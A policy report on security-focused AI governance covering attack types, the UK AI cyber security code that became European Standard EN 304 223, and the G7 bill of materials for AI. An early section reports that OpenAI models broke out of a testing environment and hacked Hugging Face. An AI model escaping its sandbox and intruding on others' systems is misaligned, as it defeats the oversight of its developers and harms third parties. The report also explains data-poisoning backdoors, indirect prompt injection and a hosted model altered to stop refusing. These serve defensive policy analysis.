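# Security-Focused Governance Models for AI and How They Are Argued in Policy Forums

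## What security-focused models ask for and where they are debated

Security-focused governance applies the methods of computer security to AI. Its advocates want developers to take a minimum set of protective measures, let testers attack their models, or provide verifiable evidence of where a model and its parts came from. The proposals range from voluntary guidance to laws that keep a product off the market until it passes an assessment. Governments, engineers, companies and campaigners debate these proposals, sometimes using "security" to mean different things.

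### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

IBM's *What is AI security?* lists several meanings for the phrase: using AI to strengthen a company's defences, protecting AI models from misuse or unauthorised access, and studying how attackers use AI. Most policy proposals concern either attacks on AI systems or attacks carried out with AI.

An attack on an AI system targets the model, its data or the software around it, and mostly harms those who rely on the system, such as a bank whose chatbot leaks account details. In an attack carried out with AI, the attacker uses the model as a tool, and the victim may never have used an AI product. The two kinds of attack also need different remedies, because a developer could protect its model perfectly and still sell one that is very good at helping people hack.

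One incident can involve both. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, October 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent (a program that uses a model to act on its own) to take over other people's poorly protected models. The agent used these models to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

Security also overlaps with the older term "AI safety". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as dealing with unintended system failures and security as dealing with deliberate hostile acts. This distinction works for most cases but not for the best-known one of 2026. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out an entire intrusion into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The intruder reached some internal datasets and several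 credentials, though the company found no sign of tampering with the public models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then said that its own models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). The same event was a security breach for Hugging Face and a safety failure for OpenAI. By the end of August, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had signed an open letter about the growing threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks on US infrastructure, according to CBS News' *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* (2026).

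### Four ways to attack an AI system

**Data poisoning** means planting material in the data from which a model learns. An attacker might, for example, publish web pages that teach a future chatbot to produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appears, a hidden response known as a backdoor. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns, also called its weights), and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned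 the backdoor, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

A model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with frontier models, the most capable of their time, and gibberish is a fairly harmless result. But Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training, with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean data weakened backdoors slowly.

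**Indirect prompt injection** means hiding an instruction in something an AI system will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with invisible text telling the recruiter's AI to approve the applicant for interview. David C explains that a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no internal boundary between its owner's instructions and a stranger's document. Engineers fixed a similar flaw in databases by making the software keep commands and data separate. David C thinks a complete fix of that sort may never exist for language models, and advises limiting what the system can do once an attacker has fooled it.

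The attack works on commercial products. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists 21 studies and incidents, six of them involving AI tools for businesses. In one, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise let an outsider extract company data by sharing a document or a calendar invitation, without anyone having to click on anything.

**Tampered model files** can give an attacker control of the computer of anyone who downloads a shared model and loads it. Some file formats let a package carry program code along with the weights, and the code runs when the model is loaded. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* describes files that worked this way. Some signs suggested that security researchers had uploaded them, but analysts at the security firm JFrog said that researchers' files usually demonstrate a flaw without causing harm, whereas these exposed users' machines to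 outside control. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, warns that malicious files still reach popular sharing platforms without triggering the platforms' security checks.

The theft of a frontier model's weights harms its developer first, but it can also harm others, because the thief can run the model on private machines where the developer can neither monitor its use nor shut it off. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, proposed five levels of protection for weights, each matched to a stronger class of thief. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the scheme to the know-how behind the models, which is harder to guard because it is held in conversations, documents and people's heads. Its framework describes what each level would require but leaves open which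 developers should reach which level, the sort of question governance proposals try to settle.

### Three instruments, and what each would tell a bank

Suppose a bank buys a customer-service chatbot from a vendor that built it on a model another firm trained. The bank wants to know whether the chatbot is safe to connect to customers' accounts, but it has not seen the training data or the developer's servers.

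*Baseline requirements* are a minimum list of security measures that every developer or operator in scope should take. One example is the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). If the vendor follows such a list, the bank learns something about the vendor's habits, such as that it keeps track of its components or has a plan for incidents. The bank learns much less about the chatbot itself, which could be vulnerable to prompt injection even if the vendor met every requirement, since no known measure removes that risk. Where nobody inspects the vendor, the bank has to rely on the vendor's own claim that it complies.

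*Security testing* means looking for a system's weaknesses or measuring its ability to cause harm. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers act as attackers. They might send the bank's chatbot messages with hidden instructions to see whether it reveals another customer's balance. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that these testers found nothing with these methods on this version. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

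Results also depend on what the testers measure. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* describes how an intruder replaced a model the company hosted for customers with a copy altered to stop refusing requests. The altered copy did as well as the original on two capability tests, but refusals fell from 98 to 1 on one set of 100 harmful prompts and from 198 to none on another set of 240. A bank that checked only the accuracy of answers during those two days would not have detected the change.

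Tests of a model's hacking ability concern attacks carried out with AI. Governments want the results, but the bank would learn little from them about its own chatbot.

An *attestation* is a statement about how something was made or what it contains, in a form that others can check or hold its author to. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of claim that a developer can sign cryptographically: that a given file is the one the developer released, that the developer made the model by a certain process from certain inputs, or that the model has some property, such as a score on a named test. The signature ties the statement to an identity and lets the buyer detect any later change to the file.

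With such a statement, the vendor could confirm that the model it downloaded is the one the developer signed, and pass that assurance on to the bank. But if someone had poisoned the training data before signing, the developer would sign the poisoned model and the check would pass. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that these methods cover nothing that happened before publication. A signed claim can also be false, and CoSAI's answer is that buyers can stop trusting whoever signed it. A customer who reaches a model over the internet has no file to check, so only the host can verify the signature, ideally just before it loads the model.

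A software bill of materials for AI (SBOM for AI, or AIBOM) is a related kind of evidence that lists a system's models, datasets, software and services in machine-readable form. If someone discovered a flaw in a widely used component, the bank could use the list to check whether its chatbot contains that component.

### Between voluntary and mandatory

A company may decline a voluntary measure without breaking any law. A mandatory measure is backed by a law or regulation, and usually by an authority that can fine a company or block its product. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, classifies the known attacks on AI and states that its guidance is voluntary and has no force of law. Voluntary documents can still influence guidance in other countries. The Australian guidance, for example, maps its list of risks onto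 NIST's classification.

Purchasing conditions lie between the two. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises buyers to put security terms into contracts, such as a right to audit the supplier or limits on training with the buyer's data. No law obliges the chatbot vendor to accept these terms, but the vendor must accept them to get the bank's business, and it is liable for a breach after signing. A government that buys a lot of software can change practices across a whole market this way.

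Legislators can also write a law that states the goal and cites a technical standard for the detail. Following the standard is formally optional, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show compliance by other means. European Union product law relies heavily on this arrangement.

Export rules let a government forbid the sale of a technology abroad, or license it on conditions, which may include how the buyer must guard the goods. Enforcement is difficult, as the US controls on advanced AI chips for China show. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that an independent group found statistical traces of restricted Nvidia chips in the published weights of several Chinese models. The researchers could not tell where the chips were or whether anyone had broken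 the rules, since Chinese companies can apparently rent such chips abroad.

### Where the debates take place

The places where people argue over these measures differ in who gets in and in what a decision there is worth.

| Kind of forum | Who attends | Who decides | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistakeholder forum, such as the UN's Internet Governance Forum | Governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society | Nobody takes formal decisions; participants discuss and organisers publish summaries | No |
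| Standards body, such as the European institute ETSI | Mainly member companies, with public agencies and research bodies | The members, by consensus or vote | Only if a contract or law makes it bind |
| Closed intergovernmental group, such as the G7 | Officials of the member governments, sometimes with invited experts | The governments, by consensus | Politically, but seldom in law |
| Summit | Leaders, ministers, company heads and other invited guests | The host leads the drafting; each government chooses whether to sign | Rarely in law |
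| Legislature | Elected members, who hear witnesses and lobbyists | The members, by vote | Yes, once the law is in force |

Regulators can issue binding rules as well, within the powers that a law gives them. A proposal may also move between forums. For example, DSIT consulted the public on its draft code and then took the text to ETSI. A closed group of government agencies produced the joint Australian guidance, which is public but was not negotiated in an open forum.

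### Four questions for any proposal

To compare proposals that seem similar at first, it helps to look at what the sponsor asks for, who checks compliance, what happens to a company that fails, and how and to whom advocates argued for the measure.

In the Australian guidance, the agencies ask organisations to quarantine outside data, verify models before use and keep a bill of materials. No outside body checks these measures, because each organisation chooses them based on its own assessment of risk. The agencies don't penalise a company that does nothing, but it faces a greater chance of a breach. They appeal to organisations' self-interest, arguing that whoever adopts AI also takes on the weaknesses of its suppliers.

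Other sponsors make different arguments because they are trying to persuade different audiences. CoSAI tells companies that producers with better security will earn more trust and a larger market share. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address policymakers as well as developers, and they present the theft of AI know-how as a national security issue.

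## The UK code that became a European standard

Between 2023 and 2025, one set of security recommendations for AI went from joint guidance by cyber agencies to a voluntary UK code and then to a European Standard. The wording became firmer and more detailed, but the measures are still voluntary. The UK government published the results of its consultation, so readers can trace which changes respondents asked for and which they didn't get.

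### From agency guidelines to a draft code

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* on 27 November 2023 together with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, according to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The countries include every G7 member, Chile, Nigeria and Singapore, but not China. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir contributed to the text, according to ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence*.

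Claire W explained in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* that the NCSC aimed the guidelines mainly at companies that build products on models hosted by someone else. They cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Lindy Cameron, who then ran the NCSC, had warned in a speech that June about the dangers of adding security to AI systems years after building them.

The guidelines are suggestions, which probably made them easy for 18 countries to endorse, but they give a buyer little to check. DSIT, the UK's technology department, wanted something firmer, so it commissioned a risk assessment, literature reviews and a survey of organisations, then drafted a code with 12 principles. It proposed publishing the code as voluntary UK guidance, then using it as the basis for a global standard. The code covers only attacks on AI systems. DSIT left attacks carried out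 with AI, and AI safety generally, to other parts of government.

### What the call for views found

DSIT asked for comments on the draft between 15 May and 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), organisations sent 68% of them. Of the individuals who replied, 44% worked in cyber security or IT and 20% were academics. NCSC's slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, count 19 responses from trade associations and membership bodies, which represent many firms, so the total somewhat understates the consultation's reach. Five responses came from governments.

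Only 72 organisations gave the location of their headquarters. Of these, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America, 11% in Asia and 7% (about five organisations) in the rest of Europe. The text that became a European Standard therefore began with very little input from continental Europe.

Of the 116 respondents who answered the question, 80% agreed with the plan, 11% disagreed and 9% didn't know. Some of the 13 or so opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted DSIT to make the requirements compulsory immediately.

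Respondents also commented on how strict each provision should be. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "can" a possibility. A firm that claims to follow the code has to meet every "shall" and may skip any "should". The table gives each principle's final name in shortened form, the support for its draft version, and one change DSIT made afterwards.

| Principle | Life-cycle phase | Support for the draft | One change DSIT made |
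|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of threats | Design | 90% | Dropped fixed time periods |
| 2. Design for security | Design | 85% | Extended duties to developers as well as operators |
| 3. Evaluate threats, manage risks | Design | 84% | Removed a data protection requirement |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | Design | 84% | Rewrote it after complaints about burden and confusion |
| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Development | 88% | Added protection for confidential training data and model weights |
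| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Development | 87% | Added terms for contracts with cloud providers |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | Development | 83% | Added a duty to re-run evaluations on released models |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Development | 87% | Turned the release of file fingerprints into a "shall" |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Development | 88% | Cut the detail on red-teaming |
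| 10. Communicate with users | Deployment | 87% | Turned guidance for users into a "shall" |
| 11. Maintain updates | Maintenance | 89% | Cut material that repeated other principles |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | Maintenance | 87% | Widened what operators should look for in logs |
| 13. Dispose of data and models | End of life | Not in the draft | Added the whole principle |

The draft was less settled than these percentages suggest. About 92 people supported the principle on testing, but 50 of them also suggested changes to it. DSIT asked whether they supported including the principle, so someone who wanted to rewrite most of it could still answer yes.

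The least popular part of the draft was its level of detail. Only 45% of the 107 people who answered thought it detailed enough to improve security, 32% thought it wasn't, and the rest didn't know. DSIT wrongly called the 45% a majority and gave this support as one reason for not adding more detail to the code. Its other reason was that it didn't want the code to be prescriptive. Instead, it commissioned a separate implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos who co-leads a widely used list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models.

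Some respondents wanted less detail on testing, objecting that the draft was too prescriptive and that no internationally agreed framework for red-teaming existed. DSIT reduced four provisions to two.

Respondents also worried about cost. Of 65 organisations, 62% expected financial or other consequences from following the code, but very few supplied figures. DSIT replied, also without figures, that a successful attack would cost more than good security. Half of respondents wanted further principles or provisions, and many of their suggestions concerned ethics, bias or safety. DSIT rejected those as outside the code's scope.

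### How ETSI turned the code into a European Standard

DSIT published the code on 31 January 2025 and submitted it, with the guide, to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. DSIT said it chose ETSI over other standards bodies because industry has a key role there, the standards are free to read, and the process is usually fast. ETSI moved quickly this time too, publishing the code's successor as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. The guide became a Technical Report, TR 104 128.

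A committee of ETSI members can approve a Technical Specification by itself. A European Standard (also called a European Norm, or EN) needs the national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) in the UK. Hall, in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, explains the procedure, which has four steps:

1. ETSI sends the draft to the national bodies. For this standard it did so on 8 September 2025.
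2. Each national body collects comments in its own country. In the UK, the AI Standards Hub, which worked with BSI and DSIT on the consultation, held an online session on 6 November.
3. The national bodies vote. The procedure closed on 8 December 2025, and ETSI records that day as the date of adoption.
4. Each national body publishes the text as a national standard or endorses it, and withdraws any national standard that conflicts with it. The deadline for both was 30 September 2026.

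An EN carries more weight than a specification because participating countries withdraw conflicting standards, so none should have a rival national standard on the same subject. This does not make the EN law in any of them.

The procedure also lets countries outside the European Union take part, including the UK. ETSI (2026) says it has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries. They include three Australian government bodies, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026).

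Large vendors and ministries can take part in ETSI's work more easily than small firms or campaign groups, because members pay an annual contribution and send their own staff to its committees. Outsiders can comment through their national body. The standard is only 16 pages long, but influencing its wording takes months of meetings. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls the work multistakeholder and lists the participants: ETSI's own experts, government departments, companies, academics and other standards bodies. The list includes no consumer groups or other civil society organisations.

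### Thirteen principles, 72 provisions and five roles

The adopted text is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223. It covers AI systems that incorporate deep neural networks, including generative AI, and excludes academic systems that nobody plans to deploy. Its 13 principles span a system's life from design to disposal and contain 72 provisions, the same number that Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported for the specification published in April.

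Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall", which makes them requirements, and 23 contain only a "should". All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements, but only two of the six on testing and one of the four on monitoring are. A company can therefore claim conformity while doing fairly little to find out how its system behaves under attack, as long as its inventories, plans and risk assessments are in order.

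The standard assigns duties to three roles:

- **Developers** create or adapt a model or system.
- **System Operators** embed a system in their infrastructure or maintain it, and this group includes contractors who do so for others.
- **Data Custodians** control permissions for the data and look after its integrity.

One organisation can hold several roles at once. The standard also defines End-users, who have almost no duties, and Affected Entities, which are people or technologies that a system affects indirectly. DSIT originally used the term "data controllers" but changed it because it already has a meaning in data protection law.

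### What the standard would require of a bank

In the earlier example of a bank that buys a chatbot from a vendor, the bank is a System Operator because it embeds the chatbot in its own systems. It is also a Data Custodian for its customers' records. The firm that trained the model is a Developer, and so is the vendor, because it adapted the model or built a system on it.

**Checking the model.** Provision 5.2.3-3 requires Developers and System Operators to repeat the evaluations of any released model they plan to use, so the vendor and the bank can't rely on the scores its maker published. But the provision doesn't specify which evaluations to run. The altered model that an intruder planted at Prime Intellect matched the original on capability tests, so a bank that re-ran only tests like those would comply with the provision without detecting the swap.

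**Limiting the chatbot's access.** Provision 5.1.2-6 applies whenever an AI system interacts with other systems or data. The chatbot may have only the permissions it needs to do its job, and someone has to assess the risk of granting them. If customers use it to ask about opening hours and card fees, it doesn't need to read account balances. If they also ask about balances, the bank might let it read only the logged-in customer's account and give it no access to payments. This is close to David C's advice on prompt injection.

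Under provision 5.1.3-2, a Developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve has to inform the System Operator, which has to inform End-users. If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, the vendor would have to tell the bank, and the bank would have to tell its customers. This duty is hard to reconcile with provision 5.1.2-2, which requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that AI systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks. No one can currently promise that for a language model that reads strangers' text, and the standard itself states elsewhere that AI systems remain riskier even after a firm has applied controls. An auditor would have to decide how much resistance counts as withstanding an attack.

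**Testing before launch.** The testing principle has two requirements. The vendor has to make sure that whatever it releases has been through testing as part of a security assessment (5.2.5-1), and the bank has to test the system before deploying it, with the vendor's support (5.2.5-2). Everything else is a recommendation:

- The bank and the vendor should use independent testers with skills relevant to the system.
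- The vendor should share its findings with the bank.
- The vendor should check that the model's answers don't let anyone reconstruct its hidden parts or training data, or gain unintended influence over the system.

The bank could meet the requirement by hiring a security firm to send the chatbot hundreds of messages with hidden instructions, or by asking two of its own engineers to try a dozen one afternoon. The provisions set no method or pass mark, and include no instruction to delay the launch if an attack works. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires the bank to apply controls to the risks it has found, but allows it to weigh the cost of those controls against its own tolerance for risk. Retesting after a major update is only recommended (5.4.1-2).

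Once the system is running, the bank must log what users and the system do (5.4.2-1). Analysing those logs for signs of a breach or unexpected behaviour is recommended but not required (5.4.2-2).

The guide published with the specification helps with some of this. Its worked examples include a company's customer chatbot, a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and books appointments, and a law firm that combines an open model with confidential casework. Firms don't have to follow the guide to conform to the standard.

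### How officials argued for the baseline

Ministers mostly presented security as a way to help AI spread. The UK government's *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy*, the press release that launched the code, promised businesses and public services the confidence to use AI and linked the measures to economic growth. Hall makes the same argument to organisations, writing that they need security throughout the life of a system to build trust and get the benefits. The argument is plausible, but the government offered little evidence that poor security holds companies back from using AI. The press release says half of businesses had suffered a cyber attack or breach in the previous year, but that figure covers attacks of all kinds, and perhaps few of them involved AI.

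The argument that the demands were proportionate was aimed at industry. According to the NCSC's slides, security experts supported the baseline because its expectations were clear, and the AI industry supported it because they were reasonable. DSIT kept to the proportionality argument when respondents asked for a mandate. It judged that regulation would burden companies, particularly smaller ones, and pointed to the 80% support for its plan. Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State, promised binding rules only for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Much of the proportionality comes from the "should" provisions and the freedom to weigh costs, which also mean that a buyer can infer less from a company's conformity.

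Officials also argued that one international baseline would be better than many national ones. ETSI tells companies that a common standard lowers compliance costs, and it has mapped the requirements to US guidance from NIST, to Singapore's guidelines and to the EU AI Act. This argument drew the most direct objections in the call for views. Some respondents pointed to work already under way in the US, the EU and other standards bodies, and some found the number of separate UK codes confusing. DSIT replied that it would stay active in those bodies too. ETSI's standard may reduce duplication if others adopt or copy it, but until then companies have one more document to compare with the rest.

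Hall describes the provisions as "clear, testable requirements", and some of them are. Anyone can check whether a firm has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, as 5.2.2-4 requires. It is harder to say what evidence would show that staff "maintain awareness" of the latest threats, or that protections for model weights are "proportionate".

### Uptake, certification and legal force

There is little evidence of how many firms use the code or the standard. The closest figure is for a related code on how boards should manage cyber risk, which DSIT launched in April 2025. According to SecureWorld's *UK Survey Shows Gap Between Perceived Security, Operational Resilience*, 16% of businesses and 16% of charities had heard of it. The figure comes from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, based on interviews held between August and December 2025. Organisations that have heard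 of a code may not follow it, and the AI code, which is for specialists, could easily be less well known. DSIT also reported that a study it commissioned had found a significant number of security firms selling services that match the AI code.

The UK text has also lagged behind the European one. DSIT promised to update the code and guide to match ETSI's versions, and in January 2026 techUK expected this to happen soon (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026). In May 2026, the code's official page still listed no update since the launch.

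A firm that conforms to the standard has no simple way to prove it. Some respondents to the call for views asked for a certification scheme, and DSIT replied that it was in discussions with the certification sector. ETSI has been preparing a specification for assessing conformity, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to the technology trade association techUK. Without an agreed method, a buyer has to trust a vendor's claim that it meets the standard or pay for an audit.

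Purchasers could give the standard more force. Under provision 5.1.2-7, a firm that works with an outside provider has to carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the standard, so a bank that followed this provision in full would pass the standard on to its vendor. Hall suggests citing it in supplier requirements and procurement. The Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* describes a voluntary pledge for the government's business partners, announced in April 2026. Signatories agree to require their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic cyber security in general. The pledge does not include the AI standard.

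The law does not require anyone to use the UK code, which Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* describes as voluntary guidance. In the European Union, a standard can help a company show that it complies with a law if the EU has formally recognised the standard for that purpose. ETSI says that its standard is well placed to support the security provisions of the AI Act, but the Estonian standards body EVS lists "None" under directives or regulations in its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

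An earlier ETSI baseline shows how this could change. EN 303 645 sets security requirements for internet-connected consumer devices, and IDM reports that Australia based mandatory rules on it, which took effect on 4 March 2026. Legislators there could point to a text manufacturers already knew, which is one practical advantage of starting with a voluntary standard.

In the UK the obvious legislative vehicle is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how the bill could better protect against AI cyber risks and loss of control, for example through reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations and learning from incidents. The minister mentioned neither the code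 nor the standard. A week later the government tabled an amendment on understanding AI cyber incidents and preventing their recurrence, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government's wider strategy, the National Cyber Action Plan, has slipped several times, and Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reports that officials now aim to publish it on 9 December 2026.

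## The G7 list of parts for AI systems

The European standard expects companies to keep track of the parts of their AI systems. Customers benefit only if companies share that information, preferably in a form that software can read. A software bill of materials for AI (SBOM for AI) is a document for doing so. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the seven governments' cyber agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which lists 50 pieces of information the document should contain. The list is voluntary, and one of the best-known advocates of the idea doubts that it sets a minimum at all.

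### From software parts to AI parts

The SBOM for AI grew out of the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components. Companies, engineers and officials have developed SBOMs in open meetings since 2018, according to the US cyber agency CISA's web page *Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, ran the early meetings, and CISA took over later. NTIA published the first list of minimum elements for an SBOM in July 2021. In September 2025, agencies from countries including India, Japan and Poland joined CISA in publishing *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity*. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

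In June 2025, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group extended the idea to AI in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which explained the purpose of an SBOM for AI and sketched some clusters of information it might hold. Experts from the G7 agencies worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026, led by Italy's and Germany's cyber agencies. They adjusted some of the original clusters, dropped others and added new ones.

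### Seven clusters, filled in for a bank's chatbot

Suppose the vendor that built a chatbot for a bank started from an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The vendor fine-tuned the model on 8,000 of the bank's old customer-service chats and runs it on rented servers. The table shows how much of the G7 list the vendor could fill in. All the entries are invented.

| Cluster | Main elements | What the vendor can enter | What the vendor cannot know |
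|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10 elements) | Who wrote the list, when and with which tool; a digital signature | Everything | Nothing |
| System level properties (9) | Components, producer, data flows, use of data, intended application | A language model, a search tool for the bank's help pages and a read-only link to balances; chats stay on the vendor's servers for 30 days | Nothing |
| Models (13) | Name, version, producer, fingerprint, licence, limitations, ancestry, training methods | Name, version, licence and size; a fingerprint of the downloaded file; an outline of the training | Whether the developer trained it on another model's answers; limitations the developer never published |
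| Dataset properties (10) | Name, content, provenance, sensitivity, fingerprint, licence | Full details of the 8,000 chats | Nearly everything about the original training data, which the developer describes as "web pages and licensed text" |
| Infrastructure (2) | Software needed to run the system; a link to a hardware list | Libraries and runtime environment | The hardware, since the cloud provider publishes no list |
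| Security properties (4) | Controls, certificates, security contact, link to known vulnerabilities | Message filters, login checks, a link to the vendor's security page | Whether the developer screened its training data for poisoning |
| Key performance indicators (2) | Security metrics; operational figures such as uptime | 6 of 400 hidden-instruction attacks succeeded; 99.8% uptime | Results of the developer's own attack tests |

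The vendor knows its own work well but relies on what the developer chose to publish about the model. If the vendor has the weights file, it can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If it doesn't have the file, as with a closed model reached over the internet, the G7 group tells whoever writes the list to put "unknown".

Most of the gaps are in the dataset cluster, and they could matter a great deal for security. If researchers found poisoned documents in a public dataset, the vendor could not tell the bank whether its chatbot's model had been trained on them. The group's instruction to write "unknown" applies to missing version numbers and hashes but not to any of the dataset elements, so a vendor could leave those lines out and the bank might never notice.

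Other elements are easy to fill in but hard to compare. A vendor may enter anything from encryption to staff procedures under "security controls". If it writes "input and output filters", the bank can't tell whether the filters stop most attacks or hardly any. The security metrics would help if every vendor ran the same test, but the group gives robustness only as an example and names no test.

### What the group left out

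The group considered adding an element for a system's autonomy, meaning how much it may decide or do without a person. The experts agreed that this would help a buyer judge the damage if an attacker took over the system, but they left it out because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, for example through safety requirements. The bank can still learn from the data flows whether the chatbot connects to the payment system, but not whether a member of staff approves each payment.

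Dmitry Raidman, chief technology officer of the software security firm Cybeats, thinks the list covers 80 to 90% of what organisations need but doesn't deal properly with runtime, according to CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*. While running, an AI agent may call outside tools or fetch documents that nobody foresaw when the vendor wrote the list.

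The G7 elements supplement those of an ordinary SBOM, which now appear in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). CISA published that text on 29 July with 17 partner organisations, which do not include the UK's NCSC, although the NCSC had helped to publish the G7 list. The general list has 17 data fields, nine about the SBOM itself and eight about each component. Those nine also appear in the G7's metadata cluster. CISA adds no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 list.

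CISA's text includes rules for how to use the data, which the G7 list lacks. Under these rules, suppliers should list every component, however deeply nested, and issue a new SBOM with each version. They should also state whether a missing entry is unknown to them or withheld. This distinction would suit AI well, because when a developer withholds the names of its training data, vendors further down the chain don't know them.

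### The case for a stricter minimum

Allan Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs, first at NTIA and then at CISA until July 2025. He praised the G7 list on the day of its release but told CyberScoop, "These aren't the minimum elements." He also said many of the clusters are "hard to measure or even hard to define" across organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

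He developed the criticism a month later in a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that a list its publishers call "not mandatory" can hardly serve as a baseline. This argument is weak, because CISA's general list also creates no requirements and still works as one. Their complaint about open-ended fields such as "security controls" is stronger, because a buyer's software can't process an entry if every supplier interprets the field differently.

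The paper gives three reasons for wanting SBOMs for AI. First, buyers who can see where models and data came from can turn down poor ones, which gives suppliers an incentive to choose better ones. Second, a company with good records can respond faster when someone discovers a flaw. Third, governments would make it clear that the usual care over suppliers also applies to the data and models inside critical systems.

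Their supply-side path aims for a shorter list that suppliers could fill in today. They suggest starting with 21 fields, mainly the names, versions, sources, licences and fingerprints of datasets and models. They warn that a dataset's origin, ancestry, country and processing history are much harder to record consistently. Their model legislation would give an official 540 days to finalise the list with a working group from academia, civil society and industry. Within another 180 days, the official would have to start changing procurement rules so that contracts for AI systems include an SBOM for AI.

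The demand-side path would start earlier, without an agreed list. Governments, companies and regulators would require suppliers to know what is in their products. A contractor would keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in each AI system, detailed enough to show quickly whether a new vulnerability affects that system. The contractor could keep the inventory private, but it would have to respond to new warnings and answer customers' questions. A European company might ask for a certificate that all the training data was collected within a data protection regime.

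Friedman and Leiserson want policymakers to pursue both paths. They fear that a list no customer demands would become an "academic exercise" without a deadline. If customers demanded SBOMs for AI before anyone had agreed on the fields, suppliers would have to prepare similar data in a different form for each customer, and industry would probably resist. When a company keeps its inventories internal, outsiders also have to trust what it says about them, though contract law and false-claims law give it some reason to be honest. The memo proposes a timetable that ends in a compulsory SBOM for AI and suggests that a neutral non-profit run the process. IST, a non-profit that convenes such groups, would fit that description.

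### Purchasing rules that already ask for parts lists

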